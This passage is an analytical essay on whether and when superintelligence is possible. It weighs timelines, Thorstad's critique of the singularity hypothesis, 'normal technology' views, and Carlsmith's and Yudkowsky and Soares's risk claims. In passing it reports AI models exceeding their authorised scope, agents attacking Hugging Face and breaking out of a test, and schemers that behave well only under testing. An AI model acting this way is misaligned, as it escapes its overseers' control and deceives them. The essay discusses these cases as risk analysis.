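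AI Futures, a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, relies more on a trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so a system that could handle 16-hour tasks would be followed a year later by one that could handle 128-hour tasks, or about three working weeks.

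This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that the test tasks resemble real work. METR, which produces the measurements, considers them unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, and the calculation starts at that point.

None of these numbers can simply replace Carlsmith's 65 per cent. An APS system has to beat the best humans, not just 90 per cent of professionals, but only at some tasks that bring power. It could therefore arrive well before AGI as the institute defines it, or after it.

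### Thorstad on the speed of progress

Older arguments about AI risk depend on speed as well as dates, because they assume that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are far more intelligent than people. This assumption is called the singularity hypothesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) disputes it but grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. Thorstad says his objections don't show that the hypothesis is physically impossible. He thinks its defenders need to show more than that such growth is physically possible, because an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence that what it predicts will happen.

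His main targets are the proportionality thesis that Chalmers defends and a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a machine by the difficulty of improving it. Let I be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. Suppose people supply a constant effort of 1, the machine supplies an effort of I, and the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I. Then

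dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I.

If human effort alone would double I every 18 months, k is (ln 2)/18 per month. The machine's intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and approaches infinity at month 18.

The explosion comes from the assumption about difficulty. If difficulty stays constant, the last factor disappears, and after 18 months the machine is only three times as intelligent as at the start. If difficulty instead rises in proportion to I, the machine is about 2.1 times as intelligent. All three versions begin at the same speed, so we could not tell from early progress which one is right.

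Thorstad argues that progress tends to get harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Bottlenecks also slow progress. Eliminating nine-tenths of a program's running time makes it only ten times faster.

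Thorstad also claims that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. The ratings make this less convincing than it seems, because their scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. He invites his opponents to offer a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's task lengths are a candidate. But developers have also been spending exponentially more on computing, so growth in that measure doesn't show that improvement is getting easier.

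Thorstad's case against a sudden intelligence explosion is strong on the evidence he gives, but it has less force against Carlsmith, whose premises don't require one. Thorstad replies that slower progress would give rivals time to compete for power and people time to respond, and that less extraordinary machines may not be able to disempower everyone. Both points concern Carlsmith's fifth premise, which Carlsmith gave a probability of only 40 per cent.

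### Building a system and putting it to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that the effects of AI will take a long time to arrive even if the technology improves quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They present their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI.

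In its overview, *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". This criticizes the usual conception of intelligence as a single scale that a machine can climb indefinitely. The remark sounds like a claim of logical impossibility, but someone who rejects that scale can still define a superintelligent agent by how it compares with the best humans at particular tasks. That definition may be vague, but it isn't contradictory.

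The prediction concerns the path from a method to its effects. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* divide this path into inventing a method, developing products, early adoption, and the slower process of people adapting to those products. For example, language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Narayanan thinks there is a big gap between the two, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful.

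In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about how slowly the labour market will change, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A technology that is adopted slowly can still be unusual. It can also be dangerous, because an agent doesn't need millions of customers to break into a company's systems.

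OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difference between building a model and deploying it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release to the public. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The model already existed, so it was technologically possible, but that didn't settle whether OpenAI would let the public use it.

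The decision is evidence about Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and it did in this case. He also expected less responsible developers to deploy risky systems anyway and put pressure on the others, and one company's restraint doesn't refute that. An unreleased model can still pose a risk, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

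### Safety claims have grades too

Yudkowsky and Soares make a much more confident claim than Carlsmith. As Lawfare quotes it, if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim contains no date, and because it is conditional, it could be true even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence.

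Carlsmith's figures allow a rough comparison. If people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, his remaining four premises have a joint probability of about 10 per cent:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the corresponding risk for superintelligence near certainty. Their estimate differs from Carlsmith's partly because a superintelligence is more powerful than an APS system has to be. But 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists Carlsmith among their book's critics, so he also disagrees with them about how hard the problem is. Neither side doubts that dangerous systems are physically possible.

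Yudkowsky accepts that safe superintelligence is possible in principle. In his essay "AGI Ruin" (2022), he wrote that people who had a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks the obstacle is that nobody has that knowledge yet. In Deutsch's terms this obstacle is parochial, but if Yudkowsky is right, everyone could still die because people built a superintelligence before overcoming it.

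"Safe superintelligence is possible" therefore has the same three senses as "superintelligence is possible". None of the undecidability proofs shows that safe superintelligence is logically impossible. If superintelligence is nomologically possible, a safe one very probably is too, because if high intelligence can go with almost any goal, it can also go with the goal of helping people. To count as technologically possible, safe superintelligence may have to be achievable before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

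Carlsmith's third premise reflects this last point by comparing two technological possibilities. Things can go wrong even if safe systems are possible, because they may be much harder to build than unsafe systems that look attractive.

Safety claims also differ in scope. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned with respect to power-seeking if it would not seek power on any input it could physically receive, and practically aligned if it would not do so on the inputs it will actually receive. He thinks full alignment seems very difficult. He is much less sure that practical alignment is, because developers can also limit a system's abilities, monitor it and control what it encounters.

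Tests support an even narrower claim. Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without once exceeding its authority. If its true failure rate were one in a thousand, it would pass them all only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. That may be good enough for a system that people use ten times a year, but a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail almost a thousand times daily.

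The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate precondition that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or deployment. A schemer with this knowledge could pass all 3,000 tests.

The scope of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is also unclear, because they don't say exactly what counts as "remotely like current techniques". If somebody built a safe superintelligence with modified neural networks, a defender of the claim could say that the modifications made the technique new. The claim would be easier to test if it were stated in terms of the features that make present methods fatal, such as developers' inability to choose a network's goals directly.

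### Which decisions need which grade

Someone funding fifty years of research on making superintelligent agents safe needs to assume little more than that physics permits such agents and that people have some chance of eventually building one. The completion conjecture could support the second assumption if having such an agent counts as an important capability. Dates matter here for a different reason. Thorstad warns that safety methods for today's systems may be useless for later ones, just as methods for earlier logic-based expert systems would not help much with neural networks. This warning is a stronger objection to studying the quirks of one network design than to working out what harmless behaviour is.

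The case for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence requires much more specific assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares include a draft treaty in the online resources for their book, prepared with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team. They also propose monitoring advanced chips, in a form that Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, calls "draconian". Monitoring chips makes sense if people could build a superintelligence while the treaty is in force, if doing so would take more chips than anyone can hide, and if nobody will know how to make it safe by then. If a new method worked on a few ordinary computers, inspectors could count every large data centre and still miss it. The review argues more generally that even mildly different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and policies.

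If Bostrom's conjecture is true and having a superintelligent agent is an important basic capability, a treaty banning such agents can only delay them unless scientific development in general effectively stops. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to learn how to build the agents safely.

The size of the risk also matters. A treaty that removed a fifth of the danger would reduce a 5 per cent risk by one percentage point and a 95 per cent risk by nineteen, so someone who accepts the higher figure should tolerate a much more burdensome treaty. However, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in oliviahelens's summary, that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to many kinds of failure.

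Rules for next year's models depend on what existing systems do and what their immediate successors are likely to do, not on whether superintelligence is possible in any grade. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about present harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. A legislator who believes that AGI is centuries away could still require companies to report any agent that breaks out of a test, because that has already happened.
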